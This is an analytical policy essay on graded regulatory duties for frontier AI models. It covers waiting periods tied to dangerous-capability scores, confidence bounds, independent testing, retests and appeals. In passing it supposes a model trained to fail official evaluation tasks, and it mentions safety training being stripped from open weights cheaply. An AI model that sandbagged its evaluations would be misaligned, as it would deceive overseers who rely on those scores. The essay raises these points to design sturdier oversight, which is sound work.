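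Insurance is the duty most like bank capital, since it pays for losses after other safeguards have failed. But the specimen requires only $250 million of cover for a model that scores 65, and money can't reverse a death. Insurance should therefore supplement the other duties, and a developer should not be allowed to weaken its security by buying more cover.

Access restrictions may have to be very strict to keep harm below a set limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the extra harm from cyberattacks if the public could use a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Keeping that harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The inputs are illustrative guesses, but on those figures, shutting out half of all attackers would not be nearly enough.

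A model may also have several dangerous abilities. If it scores 45 on hacking and 65 on biology, the average of 55 would understate the more serious danger. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access and place a system in the highest tier indicated by any single measure. A rule covering several abilities should likewise use the highest score, here 65, for any duty that protects against both dangers.

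### One cliff, steps or a slope

The waiting period is the easiest duty to compare across differently shaped rules. A cliff might require a 60-day wait at scores of 50 or above and none below. Ten-point steps might require 10 days from a score of 40, 30 days from 50 and 50 days from 60. The slope adds two days per point, as in the specimen rule. The steps and the slope also include the stop above 70.

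The laboratory's result has a standard error of 4 points, and for now the rule uses the result without adjustment. Each cell shows the wait the model should have, followed by the chance or size of a mistake.

| True score | Single cliff at 50 | Ten-point steps | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | No wait; 40% chance of 60 days | 10 days; 41% chance of the wrong band, nearly always 30 days | 18 days; wrong by about 6 days on average |
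| 51 | 60 days; 40% chance of no wait | 30 days; 41% chance of the wrong band, nearly always 10 days | 22 days; wrong by about 6 days on average |
| 69 | 60 days; almost no chance of a mistake | 50 days; 41% chance of the wrong band, nearly always a blocked release | 58 days; 40% chance of a blocked release |

The models at 49 and 51 are almost equally dangerous. With a perfect test, their waits would differ by 60 days under the cliff, 20 under the steps and 4 under the slope.

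Steps reduce the effect of each misclassification, but they don't make misclassification rarer for these two models. Averaged over all possible readings, the wait is wrong by about 24 days under the cliff, 8 under the steps and 6 under the slope, so most of the improvement comes from splitting the cliff into three steps. Steps also create new boundaries, so a model at 59 has about a 1% chance of being misclassified under the cliff but 41% under the steps.

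For the model that scores 69, the graded rules are worse than the cliff. A reading two points too high turns a 58-day wait into a blocked release, and the slope below 70 doesn't make that jump smaller. Anyone who adds a stop to a graded rule has to focus most of the testing effort near the stop.

Scores clustered just below 50 and 60 would show that developers are avoiding the steps. On the slope, an overseer would have to compare official scores with those that outside researchers get on similar tasks, and investigate if the gap keeps widening.

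### Where the duties begin

Because the wait increases gradually from the floor, setting the floor slightly wrong does little harm. Moving it from 40 to 42 shortens each wait by only four days. The choice matters more for identity checks and security requirements, which start abruptly at 40. Regulators have little guidance on where to set the floor. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) points out that they lack methods for deciding even when requiring an evaluation is proportionate.

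Anterola and colleagues also propose graduated thresholds for hacking, but tie the lowest one to an event. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no model had done before 2026. They argue that this threshold is harder to dispute than a chosen success rate. The specimen could do the same by making 40 the score at which models first complete a whole attack.

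The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) waives its security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so the threshold rises as developers publish better models. If a published model scores 55, protecting the weights of a model that scores 50 achieves little, because a thief could download the better one. The waiver makes sense for weight security, but it lets one careless publication lower every other developer's duties.

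The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would put frontier AI under the Commerce Department, grades developers' duties by their size. The middle tier starts at $1 billion of AI spending over three years and the top tier at $10 billion, and each also has a minimum revenue. Like the compute thresholds in existing laws, a developer's size is easy to measure but a poor substitute for a test result.

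If the specimen rule's floor of 40 is too high, investigators will trace real attacks to models that scored below it. Nearly every new model, including those that contribute nothing to attacks, will score above the floor if it is too low.

### Which reading counts

A reading of 55 with a standard error of 4 could easily come from a model whose true score is 60. The specimen therefore uses an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true score exceeds no more than about 5% of the time:

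official score = reading + 1.645 × standard error = 55 + 1.645 × 4 = 61.6

The wait rises from 30 days to 43, and the model moves into the strictest band for access and security.

On the slope, adding 6.6 points to every model's score has the same effect as starting the duties at 33.4. Unlike a lower floor, though, the bound gives the developer a reason to pay for better testing, because the margin shrinks when the test is more precise. With an error of 2 points, the same reading gives a bound of 58.3 and a wait of 37 days.

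At the stop, the bound exchanges one kind of mistake for another.

| True score | Chance of a blocked release using the reading | Chance using the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | 20% |
| 69 | 40% | 92% |
| 75 | 89% | 99.8% |

Without the bound, about one in nine models at 75 would get past the stop, but adding it would put a fifth of the models at 60 through verification they should not need. That trade-off is reasonable if verification takes weeks, but not if no verifier is available for a year. With the bound, the stop takes effect at a reading of 63.4, so an overseer should look for clustering there as well as just below 70.

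A template safety framework from METR, which evaluates AI models, supports a cautious reading because it sets unacceptable levels of risk with "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty". The example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has no such margin, so the system is acceptable because its estimated risk of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.05, its upper bound would be 0.26, and the system would be unacceptable if judged by that bound.

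Anterola and colleagues take the opposite approach for their lowest threshold, which applies only when the lower confidence bound on the model's rate of completed attacks is above zero. This is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the threshold, but one success in ten runs still does, because their formula then gives a lower bound of about 0.25%. A model that succeeds 20% of the time also has an 11% chance of failing all ten runs and avoiding the threshold.

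They could not just switch to an upper bound, because after ten failures in a row the upper end of the same interval is still about 31%, and no number of failures brings it to zero. A lower bound suits a threshold based on whether an ability exists at all. When a score has to stay below 70, an upper bound counts uncertainty against the developer.

The bound fails if the laboratory understates its error, for example by counting many versions of one task as separate tasks. Retests on new tasks would then differ from the first results by more than the stated error.

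### Averaging tasks instead of years

The Fed can average two years of bank results because a bank keeps many of the same loans from one year to the next. A new AI model may have little in common with its predecessor. If last year's model scored 45 and this year's scores 65, averaging them gives 55 and cuts the wait from 50 days to 30. Models usually improve, so averaging across generations would nearly always understate the danger.

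A laboratory can average repeated runs of the same model, but this may not help much. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem on all five runs or failed on all five. Most of the uncertainty came from which problems were in the test, and more runs of the same problems can't reduce that. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

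The formula is:

variance of the score = (variation between tasks + variation between runs ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Suppose the specimen's error of 4 points comes from one run of 100 tasks, with the same mix of variation as the median model. A laboratory that has a budget for 400 runs can use them in two ways.

| Test design | Standard error | Official score for a reading of 55 | Wait |
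|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 4.0 | 61.6 | 43 days |
| 100 tasks, four runs each | 3.6 | 60.9 | 42 days |
| 400 tasks, one run each | 2.0 | 58.3 | 37 days |

New tasks are a better use of the money than repeated runs if they are cheap to build. A realistic simulated network isn't cheap, and on the programming benchmark repeated runs became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Results may also vary more from run to run on long attacks than on short programming problems. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts.

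The draft rule therefore starts with a pilot of two or three runs per task, which Zhou and colleagues found enough to estimate both kinds of variation. The laboratory then fixes the number of tasks and runs before the official test and counts every run. It should calculate the error across tasks, because treating all the runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems.

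It also fixes the model's computing budget. In the simulated attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A laboratory that sets the budget too low will report low scores, and customers with larger budgets will then do things that seemed impossible from the official result.

### Who runs the test

The developer has an interest in a low score, so the specimen requires an outside laboratory to conduct the official runs. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September to make audits mandatory and independent. The developer should still help the laboratory set up the model, because outsiders who don't know the model well may fail to bring out its full ability.

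*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds while designing the test instead of debating them after the results are in. It also recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it. For the specimen, this means including many tasks that separate models at 65 from models at 75.

The laboratory should keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly. A model trained to fail the official tasks would do much better on new ones of similar difficulty. Separately, a laboratory that depends on one developer for its income would tend to report lower scores than other laboratories testing the same models.

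### What takes effect without another decision

The specimen's graded duties take effect without a ruling, as the US limits on bank payouts do. If the laboratory files an official score of 61.6, a 43-day wait starts that day. The stop also takes effect automatically, but a verifier has to decide when to lift it.

The specimen rule does not require officials to prove that a disaster is near, but two recent proposals require something close to that. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge could halt a model only over an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent risk on a similar scale. An order could be limited to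 certain users, purposes or channels of access.

Those powers would avoid many mistaken blocks, but they would seldom apply before a release, because a high score on a hacking test rarely proves that a particular attack is coming. They would be a useful addition to the specimen for dangers the test has missed. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball instead defines a safety framework as the developer's own policy on capability thresholds, "staged mitigations" and criteria for pausing. That would leave each developer to write its own version of the specimen.

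To lift the stop, the verifier needs evidence about the safeguards, because repeating the capability test would only show again that the model is dangerous. Anterola and colleagues list suitable measurements, including how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users get around monitoring, and how well the developer protects accounts and weights.

An automatic rule fails when exceptions become routine, which an overseer would see in a growing list of waivers. If verification becomes a formality, a verified stop fails as well. Every verifier would then approve every model, and developers would favour the verifiers that finished fastest.

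### Retesting a changed model

Developers update their models often, and fully testing every update would be wasteful. The U.S. House bill requires a new risk assessment report after a "substantial modification", such as publishing the weights or letting customers retrain the model, and leaves the detailed criteria to a regulator. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has developers run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by measures such as time, training compute or number of users.

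Under the specimen rule, a model always needs a full test when the developer publishes its weights or gives it powerful new tools. For other updates, the developer runs a short test, and a full test is required if the score is at least 5 points above that of the last officially tested version. If each update were compared only with the one before it, five updates of 2 points each could take a model from 49 to 59 without a full test, even though its wait should have grown from 18 days to 38.

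If a model's weights are open, the laboratory should also test a retrained copy and use the higher score. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain would also place a system one tier higher until its developer supplies the missing safety evidence. Similarly, the specimen adds 10 points to a changed model's old score until the new score is available.

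If the triggers are too loose, customers and outside researchers will report new abilities while the official score stays the same. Many updates that each raise the short-test score by just under 5 points would suggest that developers are timing releases to avoid the trigger.

### Appeals, and what applies in the meantime

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting a model. The House bill's timetable for emergency orders offers a useful pattern for one. An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the government, which must justify the order, has 30 days to decide. A provisional order expires within 45 days, so the government can't keep a model off the market by delaying its decision.

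In the specimen, the developer also has 10 days to appeal, and a second laboratory then has 30 days to test the model on fresh tasks. The first score applies until the second is ready. For a model with an official score of 61.6, the appeal can take up to 40 days of the 43-day wait, so a successful one can shorten the wait only slightly, though it can also ease the other duties. A model that scores above 70 is blocked, so those 40 days could be expensive for its developer, which is a good reason for the second laboratory to test blocked models first.

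Like banks, developers will appeal only against errors that hurt them. Suppose they know their models' true scores and appeal every time a reading is too high. If the retest result replaces the first, readings across all models will be 1.6 points too low on average, which shortens the typical wait by about three days. If the rule averages the two results instead, the average shortfall drops to 0.8 points.

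Averaging doesn't remove the bias, so the overseer also picks one model in five at random for a laboratory to retest. It then uses the average of the old and new results, whether the score goes up or down. If scores keep falling on appeal but rise in the random retests of models whose developers did not appeal, the appeals process is still making official scores too low.
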